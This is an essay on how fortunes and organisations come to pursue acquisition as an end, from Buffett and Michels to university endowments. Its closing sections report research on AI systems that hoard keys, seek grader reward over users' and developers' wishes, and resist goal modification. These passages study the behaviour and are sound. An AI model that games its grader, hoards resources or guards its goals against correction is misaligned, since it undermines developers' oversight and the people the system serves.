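Buffett's case shows how a fortune can outgrow donations even when its owner is serious about giving. In 2006 he set aside shares worth 83 per cent of his wealth and began donating 5 per cent of the remaining shares each year. But according to *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), his fortune grew faster than he gave it away, and he eventually admitted that his original plan was not "feasible". *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he has since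 redirected his donations to charitable organisations run by his family. Neither change suggests that he has stopped wanting to give.

*Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) quotes the Giving Pledge organisation's reply to the audit, which said that the report relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The data are incomplete, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't trace anonymous gifts. But they did count the original signers' gifts to foundations, which came to $164 billion, about 80 per cent of all the giving they found.

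Chuck Collins, one of the researchers, was more forgiving in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), where he said the growth of these fortunes was "not the fault of the billionaires". That seems too lenient, since a person whose shares have doubled in value can give away twice as much. Founders may be reluctant to do so because, like Vanderbilt, they don't want to give up control.

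Signing the Giving Pledge is also a poor guide to who wants to give. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Melinda French Gates has acknowledged that some people join "because it looks good". If so, some of the signers who gave little never had giving as their purpose. By contrast, Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that the investor George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76 per cent of his wealth. Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports Buffett's defence that the pledge created a new norm among the very rich, which could be true even if many signers fall short.

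### People who left, and people who couldn't

Some signers of the Giving Pledge have openly changed their minds. Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* reports that Brian Armstrong, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, withdrew in 2024, and that Ellison "amended" his pledge to support profit-making ventures. The investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signers to leave, and told the New York Times that most of those he had talked to at least regretted signing.

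Armstrong has since argued that philanthropy does more harm than good, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Are Everything That Is Wrong With Humanity'* (2026). If he believes that companies help people more than charities do, he could drop the pledge and still want to help people, having changed his mind only about how to do it. But that belief is convenient for someone who owns a company, and he would be more convincing if he gave up a large part of his fortune to help people in some other way.

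People who pledge their wealth to a purpose can still abandon that purpose if the pledge is revocable. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values the pledged shares at almost $80 billion. The company's filing describes the promise as voluntary and revocable.

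Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, did not leave himself that choice. In 1984, while still in business, he secretly transferred almost everything he owned to a charitable foundation. The shops went on making money for decades, but the profits were no longer his to keep. He lived modestly, and by the time he died in 2023 he had given away his entire fortune of about $8 billion. He clearly went on acquiring wealth for a purpose and kept the purpose. But he was unusual, and people who want to hold on to their money would presumably refuse to sign an irrevocable transfer, so his example doesn't show that one would work for them.

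Carnegie kept his purpose without any such device, but he took much longer to act on it. Lichtenberg reports that his giving took 18 years and paid for 2,509 libraries. He did most of this giving after he sold his steel company in 1901. In 1900 he was in his sixties, long past his own target for retiring, and still getting richer, even though he had written that it was a disgrace to die rich. An observer at that time could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that he had lost sight of what the money was for.

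## Do organisations that build up capacity lose their purpose?

Carnegie could still decide in old age what his fortune was for, but an organisation can go on gathering money, staff and influence after everyone who founded it has died. Sociologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether its purpose usually survives. Their best evidence comes from close studies of a few organisations. These studies can show how people lose sight of a purpose, but not how often they do.

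*Goal displacement* happens when an organisation treats its rules, resources or survival as the aim, in place of its stated purpose. *Goal succession* happens when it openly adopts a new purpose because it has achieved the old one or can't. Suppose a charity sets out to dig a well in every village in a district. If it finishes and its trustees announce that it will now build schools, that is goal succession. If half the villages still have no well and the staff spend most of their time raising money for a bigger head office, that is goal displacement. Real cases are often less clear, since people who mainly want to keep an organisation going also have a good reason to announce a new purpose.

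### Socialists with salaries

The classic account of displacement is *Political Parties* (1911) by the German sociologist Robert Michels. He took most of his examples from the German Social Democratic Party. He had been a member from 1902 to 1907, and it was the first socialist party to reach a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

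Michels started from the weakness of individual workers, who can resist their employers only by organising. At first they control their representatives closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office, and could not negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. But ten thousand people can't meet in one room, and negotiation takes legal and economic knowledge that most of them lack. So they hire full-time officials, who soon know far more about the work than the members who are supposed to supervise them. Members then find it hard to remove the officials, who have salaries and standing to lose.

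A party with a treasury, newspapers and thousands of employees has a lot to lose from a confrontation with the government. Michels thought party officials would avoid one, and that organisation would turn from a means to socialism into an end in itself.

Michels's evidence is much better for the first half of this argument than for the second. He describes a school in Berlin that trained people for jobs in the party and the trade unions. Of 141 students, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual work, which tended to leave them discontented with the party. Evidently many workers wanted to be officials, but they could have wanted socialism too, and an official whom nobody can remove may still be devoted to the cause. Michels thought a few people end up in charge mainly because large organisations can't do without expert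 leaders, which has nothing to do with selfishness.

The party's members believed that organisation was the only way to achieve socialism, and if so, it made sense to protect it. But the same reasoning justifies putting off any risk indefinitely, as Carroll's tailor put off collecting his debt. In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund a war that they had spent years promising to oppose, partly because they feared that the government would otherwise suppress the party. Many people regard the vote as proof that Michels was right, though it may have had less to do with officials guarding their jobs than it seems, because plenty of ordinary members supported the war too.

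Jacobin, a socialist magazine, accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties but considers Michels's "iron law" seriously flawed. His evidence supports little more than that tendency.

### Rules that nobody questions

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave a different explanation in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). He described officials who protect the organisation's rules rather than, as in Michels's account, the organisation itself.

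An office that handles thousands of cases needs staff who follow the rules reliably. Merton compared their training to the design of a bridge, which engineers make stronger than it needs to be. To make sure clerks obey the rules under pressure, an office has to make them more devoted to the rules than the work requires. Clerks then come to treat the rules as absolute and forget what they were for. Their devotion makes the office efficient on most days, but useless in cases that the people who wrote the rules never imagined.

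Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American ship, with an American expedition, to a base on land that the United States had some claim to.

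The bureau had a reason for this seemingly absurd decision. To count the base as American soil, it would have had to take a position on an international question over which it had no authority. A clerk who won't settle a territorial claim just to help one deserving applicant may understand the purpose of the rules well. Merton gave few other cases, and no figures on how often officials put rules before results.

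Merton considered what motivates officials to follow rules. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward them for never breaking a rule, and a clerk who obeys for that reason is using the rules as a means to a comfortable retirement. But Merton thought pride was probably more important. Officials identify with their way of working and resent changes that outsiders impose on it. He found the same pride in pickpockets, who delight in the especially risky feat of emptying a man's left front trouser pocket. In a footnote he credited Allport's work on functional autonomy with the fullest account of the psychology, and said his own essay complemented it by describing the conditions that encourage such motives to form. He had already applied the idea to whole groups in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), which describes groups that forget their original purposes and keep up the rituals almost obsessively.

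### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave away

Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Private power companies wanted to destroy it, so it needed allies. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how it gained them by handing its farming programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to a powerful lobby of better-off farmers. These allies then defended the TVA in Washington. Selznick called this *co-optation*, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence.

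The TVA made concessions in exchange for this support. Its farming programme did little for tenants and Black farmers, it sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor, and it gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public hands. This could happen without anyone becoming attached to rules or salaries, since each concession could look like a reasonable way to keep the dams.

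The compromise may well have been reasonable, since the TVA survived to become the largest electric utility in the United States and achieved some of its purposes while sacrificing others. Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) re-examined the same history and put more weight on political conflict and domination. One of the TVA's three original directors had been president of the University of Tennessee and believed from the beginning in working through the colleges. If his side simply won the argument, the farming programme did not lose its purpose to the need for survival, because its leaders had never agreed on what the purpose was. But in a talk fifty years after his study, reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015), Selznick still warned against separating an organisation's means from its moral ends.

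### A charity without its disease

Few organisations have achieved their purpose as completely as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to what doctors diagnosed as polio, founded it in 1938 with his former law partner Basil O'Connor. It collected small gifts through more than 3,100 county chapters. According to The Bridgespan Group, a charity consultancy, about 80 million Americans contributed, and by 1955 the Foundation was spending about 25 times as much on polio research as the National Institutes of Health. That April, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that vaccination had eliminated polio in the United States by 1979.

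Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, used the Foundation's archives to reconstruct its search for a new purpose. As early as 1953, when promising vaccines were still in development, O'Connor asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to think about a new direction. By 1954 donations were already falling, because the Foundation had told people that victory was near. Its leaders considered causes including mental health, arthritis, dental health, the common cold, the problems of old age and juvenile delinquency.

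They wanted a cause that would keep the volunteers and the small donors, so it had to affect every region and social class and offer hope that science would find an answer. Glasser told O'Connor in 1954 that people gave out of "fantasy hope", and that even a slight, distant promise of success would do. Staff worried that malformed babies would disturb the public, and decided to talk about healthy children instead. They also knew they would have to turn away most of the children affected, including those with mental disabilities, because medicine could do so little for them. In July 1958 the Foundation announced it would take on birth defects and juvenile arthritis, while continuing its work on polio.

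This was goal succession, since the Foundation openly changed its purpose after the old one was nearly complete. But its leaders chose the new end largely to make use of a means they already had, their fundraising network. Birth defects suited it well because, as Dron points out, they proved much harder to eliminate than polio, which secured the programme's future. Allport thought that people stay attached to pursuits they can never complete. The Foundation's managers had a more practical reason to prefer such a pursuit, because their success against polio had just reduced their income.

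The leaders' best defence is that the network had taken twenty years to build and could help other sick children, so closing it would have been wasteful. March of Dimes' *Our history* records that the organisation funded the development of surfactant, a treatment that helps premature babies breathe, in 1985, and launched a campaign against premature birth in 2003. But the money might have done as much good elsewhere. Critics in 1958 noted that the Foundation's new programme overlapped with the work of existing charities, such as the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, which relied on the same public for donations.

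The change was also difficult. Baghdady and Maddock (2008) report in *Marching to a Different Mission* that the Foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support when it broadened its mission, and recovered after it narrowed the mission to birth defects. This suggests that at least some volunteers cared about the charity's purpose, not only about having a charity to belong to.

The sociologist David Sills studied the Foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). He found that many already saw the Foundation as more than a campaign against one disease, and he thought this would help it find another cause. His findings may be right, but the book grew out of research that the Foundation commissioned while it was deciding what to do, and its leaders were unlikely to be looking for advice on how to close.

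### Clubs without a campaign

The Townsend movement is the usual contrast. In 1933 Francis Townsend, an elderly doctor in California, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every American over 60 who retired and spent the money within the month. About two million people joined clubs to campaign for the plan. Congress then passed the Social Security Act of 1935, which offered old people far less but took away much of the movement's urgency. By the early 1950s the clubs had lost well over 90% of their members.

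Messinger's *Organizational Transformation* (1955) examined what remained of the Townsend movement. He observed that the organised part of a movement can stay intact long after the movement has lost momentum. The Townsend leaders had turned to selling vitamins and other products to raise money, and club meetings had become social occasions, with more card games than politics. The pension plan was still the official purpose, but keeping the organisation alive had become the main activity.

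The leaders of the polio foundation were probably just as keen for their organisation to survive. But they had achieved their original purpose, whereas Townsend's leaders could adopt a new one only by admitting that they had lost. The clubs may also have been worth keeping. A widow who joined for the pension and stayed to play cards got something she wanted, and company in old age is a reasonable purpose for a club, even if its constitution didn't mention it.

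### Why do universities hold endowments?

An *endowment* is a fund that an institution invests and usually intends to keep forever, spending only part of the return. Harvard's endowment was $53.2 billion in June 2024, enough to cover about eight years of its running costs, though donors have restricted how it can use most of the money.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked what these funds are for in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990). Trustees often defend them as a matter of fairness to future students. Hansmann found this unconvincing, because future students will probably be richer than today's, and it is odd to make the poorer generation save for the richer one. He took other reasons more seriously. An endowment can carry a university through hard times, protect its reputation, and let its scholars resist outside pressure. But he doubted that these reasons justified the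 size of the richest universities' endowments or explained how the universities managed them. He later joked that private universities would look to an outsider like investment businesses that ran schools on the side.

If an endowment is insurance, a university should draw on it more heavily when times are bad. Jeffrey Brown and three colleagues tested this in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014). Most universities have a rule for how much of their endowment to spend. Suppose a university's fund has held steady at $1,000 million, and its rule is to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value over the past three years, or $50 million a year. If a crash cuts the fund to $800 million, the three-year average falls to $933 million and the rule allows about $46.7 million. That is 5.8 per cent of what is left, so the rule partly protects teaching and research by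 drawing more heavily on the fund.

Brown and his colleagues found that after losses, universities spent less than their own rules allowed. In this example, the university might spend $43 million. After unusually good years, universities followed their rules and did not make up the difference. The researchers called this *endowment hoarding*, and it was especially strong when the fund was worth less than it had been when the university's president took office. Endowment losses also led to staff cuts.

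The most revealing detail is that spending depended on what the fund was worth on the president's first day. A cautious president has good reason to spend less after a crash, since a smaller fund is less able to survive another one, and many American states used to restrict spending from a gift that had fallen below its original value. But neither reason depends on the fund's value when the president took office. Presidents seem to have treated that figure as a score, and the universities gave up some of their teaching and research to protect it. This comes close to failing the sacrifice test, though the presidents may have cared about the score only because it affected their reputations.

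Simmel described a standing army as preparation for a war that everyone hopes to avoid. An endowment is similar, so a year in which trustees don't use it proves little. Harvard had reason to use its endowment in 2025, when the federal government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants after the university rejected its demands. Harvard put $250 million of its own money into the affected research. A university with no savings would have found it much harder to refuse. But Columbia, with an endowment of almost $15 billion, settled with the government that summer, so a large fund does not guarantee independence.

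Many charities have too little in reserve. In a 2025 survey by the Nonprofit Finance Fund, about half of the American non-profits that responded had enough cash for three months or less. The Urban Institute found that about a third of non-profits had government funding cut, delayed or stopped in early 2025. A food bank that depends on such grants may need six months of reserves to keep feeding people, so saving that much would not suggest that its managers value money for its own sake.

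### Cash that belongs to someone else

The same question is easier to test in companies, because a company that has no good use for its cash can pay it to shareholders. The economist Michael Jensen, in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), defined *free cash flow* as the cash left after a company has funded every project likely to earn more than the money could earn elsewhere. He argued that managers are reluctant to pay this cash to shareholders because more resources give them more power, larger companies tend to pay their managers more, and managers who fund projects with the company's own cash don't have to persuade investors.

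Jensen's main example was the oil industry. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, companies had far more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling. Many kept exploring anyway, although investors marked down the shares of companies that announced more exploration. Others bought unrelated businesses such as retailers. Jensen recommended debt, because interest payments force a company to pay out cash it could otherwise keep. Jarrad Harford later found that cash-rich companies made worse acquisitions than others, and estimated that they destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash.

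But large reserves aren't always a sign of this problem. Much of what looks like hoarding is precaution, as it is with retired savers. Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz reported in 2009 that the average American industrial company's cash rose from 10.5 per cent of its assets in 1980 to 23.2 per cent in 2006. They attributed the rise largely to riskier income and more spending on research, which a company can't easily stop and restart, and found no evidence that conflicts between managers and owners had contributed.

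Even where Jensen is right, managers want cash only as a means to power, pay and freedom from interference. A company can therefore accumulate money that serves none of its owners' purposes, even though nobody who works there wants money for its own sake.

### Organisations that closed

Some organisations close once they have achieved their purpose. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, closed within a year of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to legalise it nationwide. The Anti-Corn Law League, which fought British tariffs on imported grain, disbanded after Parliament voted to repeal them in 1846. Its leaders revived it in 1852, when a government friendly to tariffs took office, and disbanded it again once the danger had passed. So an organisation can close without losing its capacity, as long as its members still know each other and would be willing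 to organise again.

Other organisations set a closing date in advance. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune from the retailer Sears, Roebuck, helped build almost 5,000 schools for Black children in the South. He distrusted permanent endowments and told the trustees of his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932 and they finished in 1948. Chuck Feeney's foundation closed in 2020. In 2025 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend about $200 billion by the end of 2045 and then close.

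A closing date prevents the accumulation that worried Hansmann, but it suits some purposes better than others. A foundation can spend its last dollar on vaccines and close, but a university that spent all its money would leave its students without teachers. Setting a closing date is also easier for a founder than for employees, who would be voting to abolish their own jobs.

### A purpose can disappear without anyone changing their mind

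A person loses an end only if their desires change, but an organisation can lose one through ordinary staff turnover. Suppose twelve people who have lost children to a disease start a charity to cure it. Thirty years later they have all retired, and their successors are competent people who answered a job advertisement. Nobody has come to love a means for its own sake. The founders may care about the cure as much as ever, and the new staff never cared about it as much as they did. Allport's theory helps little here, because the motive that keeps the charity going was never the motive that started it. Recruiting people who share the purpose should slow the change, although Michels's party school shows how easily a school that trains believers can also attract people who want a job.

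Measurement can have the same effect. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for those parts will draw effort away from the rest. A charity's board can see how much its director raised last year, but may not know for decades whether the research the charity funded was any good. If the board rewards her for raising money, she will sensibly spend more time with donors and less with scientists. She may regret this, and every board member may still want the cure. The problem is milder for individuals such as Hsee's volunteers, who worked harder for points that bought a less popular ice cream, because they at least knew which flavour they liked.

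Organisations that look after themselves are the most likely to last. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 charities put their own survival first, and 1 per cent of these close each year, compared with 5 per cent of the other 900. After fifty years, about 61 of the 100 are left (100 × 0.99⁵⁰) and about 69 of the 900 (900 × 0.95⁵⁰). The self-preserving charities have grown from 10 per cent of the total to 47 per cent, although no charity has changed its purpose. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, describe a basic dispute in their field over whether organisations change because the people in them adapt or because the environment eliminates some of them.

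The case studies may overstate how often organisations become preoccupied with their own survival, because they tend to cover organisations that survived. A charity that did its work and closed leaves no officials to interview, and sociologists are less likely to study it. A fairer study would list every campaign that began in, say, 1980 and find out what became of each one, including those that won, gave up or ran out of money within a few years.

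## Does the human evidence carry over to other acquisitive agents?

Charities that put their own survival first can become common even if no charity ever changes its purpose. Some researchers worry about a similar outcome on a much larger scale, with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that gather money, computing power or territory. The human evidence suggests an argument for this worry:

1. People who acquire things for a purpose often come to value acquiring them.
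2. Other agents that training or competition has shaped to acquire things will do the same.
3. The new end crowds out the old one.
4. So a world led by such agents will lose whatever the acquisition was for.

The claim that people often come to want money for itself is too strong. Some probably do, but nobody has measured how many, and most of the savers economists have studied had other good reasons to save. Even fewer people must lose sight of what they were saving for, since someone who comes to love watching her balance grow may still buy the house. And a world led by agents that cared only about acquiring might not lose everything else, since a bank run only for profit will finance a clinic if its customers can pay for one.

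Whether the human evidence applies to other agents is harder to assess, because agents can end up treating acquisition as an end in itself in at least three ways. An agent may start out wanting something else and change during its life, as Mill's miser does. Training may give it the wrong goal from the beginning, because pursuing the means earned as much reward as pursuing the end. Or all agents may keep their original goals while those that value acquiring outgrow the rest.

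Nearly all the human evidence is about how individuals change during their lives. A miser's biography isn't evidence of whether greedy companies outlast generous ones, or of what a computer program will learn from a badly chosen reward. So the conclusion could still be true even if it can't be inferred from human psychology.

### Why a good reasoner might not drift

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system which can foresee the effects of changing its goals will usually try to prevent such changes. This is the main reason to doubt that capable machines would change as misers do. Suppose a machine raises money to build clinics and predicts that ten years of fundraising will leave it caring only about money. The clinics would then never open, so the machine has a reason to protect its goal now, much as Chuck Feeney protected his by irrevocably giving away his fortune while he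 was still earning it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar argument. If this argument is right, human drift may come from psychological features that a better reasoner would lack. People form habits without noticing, can't inspect their own motives and rarely foresee what a career will do to them.

Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might add revenge to its goals because rivals who knew this would be afraid to attack. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website, adds that a system which had become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. It would give up part of its end to get more of the means. This could be sensible if poverty would otherwise stop it from achieving anything, but after enough such bargains, little of the original goal might be left. The Tennessee Valley Authority made similar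 concessions to its allies.

A bigger limitation is that the argument depends on the agent already having the right goal. If it has the wrong one, it will protect that instead. Omohundro imagined a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can change the number without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as the outcome they want in the world.

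But the designers of most modern AI systems don't write the goal into the program. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Whatever goal the program ends up with depends on what led to reward, and a program that seeks the means can sometimes get as much reward as one that seeks the end.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration. They trained a program to play a maze game containing keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

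The researchers then tested the program in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it turned to the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to collect those, leaving chests unopened.

Training had done little to discourage this behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the game to compare a player who wants only chests with one who also wants keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the second player picks up keys a little too early but goes on to open chests, so the two earn similar rewards. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the second player makes long detours and the difference becomes obvious. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were also easier to learn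 about because the program came across them more often than it opened chests.

Although this looks like miserliness, the program had not lost an earlier end, since nothing suggests that it first pursued chests and later switched to keys. It was also no longer learning during the test, so it could not adjust to the extra keys being useless. In that respect it resembled a saver who never tries to spend her money, and further training in the new mazes might well have corrected its behavior. Langosco and colleagues report no figure for how often it hoarded keys.

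It is also unclear what such a program wants, if anything. In another game, the researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. One part of the program chose its moves, and another estimated how good its position was. When the researchers made the wall passable, the second part rated the spot beside the wall highest, but the first carried on through the wall in all 114 cases. Robinson and Berridge separated wanting from liking in animals, and there was a similar split in this program between the moves it chose and the position it rated highest.

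When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much better at going for the coin itself. Varied training helps because it includes cases in which the means and the end conflict.

### Models that side with their grader

Developers now train large language models in a similar way, using an automated *grader* to score their answers. They want high scores only as a sign that the model is doing what they intend. A model could instead learn to seek the scores, and nobody would notice as long as the grader rewarded the intended behaviour.

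Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference. They took copies of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. They taught one version that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They then gave both versions a coding task in which the model had to choose between finishing and keeping a promise.

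| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In 14 coding tests, later copies were also generally more inclined to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The model's choices changed much less during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so later copies had not simply become more responsive to anything they read.

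Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Their results therefore don't show that approval had become an end for o3. Economists have the same trouble distinguishing a miser from someone who fears poverty. A version of the use test might help. Researchers could convince a model that a grader would still score it but that nobody would ever use the score. A model that sought approval only for protection should then stop trying to please the grader. For a model that kept trying, approval would be either an end or something like a habit.

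The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter.

A model that gets a high score in an unintended way may not be seeking reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known program that steered a boat in a racing game. It went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a reward and so could not have been seeking one. The key-collecting program was probably similar. A machine could therefore pile up resources indefinitely without wanting them the way Mill's miser wants money.

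### Which traits spread in training?

Researchers have begun to predict which behaviours training will strengthen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from the study of natural selection. If a behaviour makes up a fraction *p* of a model's responses, its log-odds are *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Let *g* be how far the behaviour's reward lies above that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. Then

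$$\frac{dL}{dt} = kg$$

where *k* is a constant that depends on the training method. Suppose a behaviour starts in 1 per cent of responses and *kg* adds 0.5 to *L* for every hundred steps of training. After a thousand steps, it will appear in about 60 per cent of responses. If it earns less than the alternatives by the same margin, it will appear in fewer than one in 10,000.

The Beam researchers could predict, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning, whether bad habits such as unnecessary formatting would grow or shrink under different rewards. The equation may also explain why key hoarding persisted. Where chests were plentiful, a preference for keys barely hurt the program's performance, so *g* was close to zero. In mazes with too many keys, *g* would be strongly negative and the preference should disappear.

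Varied training may not be a general cure, because it may encourage other traits, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards helps in both mazes and coding tasks, while a trick specific to mazes helps only there. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough.

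Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Simmel thought money attracted people because it could buy anything on sale. A tendency to gather resources might similarly spread during training because resources help with so many tasks. But a model that gathered resources and then used them would usually score higher than one that kept them, so training should favour hoarding only where it barely lowers the score. None of these studies tested whether models come to pursue resources for their own sake.

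### Does having a purpose slow an agent down?

Competition could produce a world of hoarders even without any mistake in training, though the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman doubt that it would. Christiano thought competition would favour patience rather than greed, because anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals, whatever they eventually want to do with the resources. An agent that wants to fill a galaxy with happy people should therefore expand as eagerly as one that only wants to expand.

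Shulman imagined two civilisations that send out self-copying space probes. One wants to create happy lives and the other wants only to spread. The first can expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives when there is little left to claim. He suggested that the few extra instructions its probes carry might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race would end before such a small delay mattered. Probes could also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would keep the purpose from mutating.

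Like the retired shopkeeper's plan, this one is to accumulate first and enjoy it later, but on a cosmic scale. A reader objected that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control, and Shulman replied that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient person. The human evidence is a useful warning, since people who put off spending often put it off again, but it applies to the probes only if they share the weaknesses that make people do this.

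In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned whether having a purpose beyond growth puts an agent at so little disadvantage. He imagined "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, but agents that wanted to use the galaxy would refuse to. Two ordinary rivals could agree not to waste galaxies like this, but locusts would have no reason to agree because they want to burn things.

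Shulman and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how much a purpose puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage. If the purpose only takes up a little computer memory, the disadvantage is negligible, but if it requires the agent to leave resources unburned, the disadvantage could be large. Shulman accepted that his well-meaning civilisation would also burn resources where this gave it a large enough advantage. The answer then depends on how much faster a civilisation can move by burning resources, and on whether a slower one can defend what it already holds. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that there was about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space.

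Carlsmith also pointed out that preventing one's goals from changing may take a lot of resources, so agents that don't do it could have an advantage. This makes Omohundro's argument less reassuring, because the agents with the most reason to protect their goals might lose to agents that don't protect theirs. Carlsmith thought that valuing useful things for their own sake might also help agents compete. But he admitted that choosing locusts as the rival was a bit of a cheat, since one can nearly always invent values that would beat one's own.

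In 2004, Bostrom raised the related concern that activities people value for their own sake, such as play and conversation, might one day stop helping anyone to compete. Agents that spent time on them would then lose ground to agents that only worked. Agents that still valued these activities for their own sake would become a smaller and smaller part of the world, even though no agent had mistaken a means for an end.

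Christiano's reply to such worries depends on agents being good planners, and he accepted that people and organisations often aren't. A poor planner can sometimes best reach a goal by wanting the means for their own sake. Animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so they evolved direct appetites for things that helped them survive and reproduce. Organisations that value growth for itself also seem to grow more aggressively than those that would have to keep working out why growth serves their other goals. Langosco and colleagues cite a similar finding that programs with limited experience or computing power often achieve more of the true goal when researchers train them to pursue a substitute.

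A commenter on Christiano's essay *Why might the future be good?* objected that agents with stable goals might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, and that many AI researchers preferred to build a "heuristic soup". Today's language models seem closer to that description than to Omohundro's ideal reasoner, because their tendencies come from training and can vary between tasks. This makes it less safe to assume that they will reliably preserve a purpose, though it doesn't show that they will drift as people do.

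### Bodies, heirs and copies

Even AI systems that learn or compete in humanlike ways differ from people in several respects that affect how much they can acquire.

| Feature | People | AI systems | Risk that acquisition never serves its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily limits | Get full and tired | Stop only if their goals or instructions include a limit | Higher |
| Death | Have a limited time to spend | Could run indefinitely | Higher |
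| Heirs | Leave wealth to people with other wishes | Could hand over to successors with identical goals | Lower if the goals are good, higher if not |
| Copying | Can't duplicate their characters | Could run as millions of copies | Lower or higher, for the same reason |
| Editable goals | Can't rewrite a motive directly | Developers can retrain them | Lower, if developers notice the problem |

Bodily limits matter less than they seem to, because they don't apply to every kind of acquiring. People feel full when they have eaten enough, but they have no similar bodily signal for money. Hsee's volunteers were an exception, since they apparently worked for chocolates until they were tired, and a program that doesn't tire would have kept going.

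A larger difference is that people die. Carnegie put off giving for decades, but he knew he couldn't put it off forever. An AI system that always planned to spend its resources later might never have to choose, and its purpose could go unserved for as long as if that purpose had been lost.

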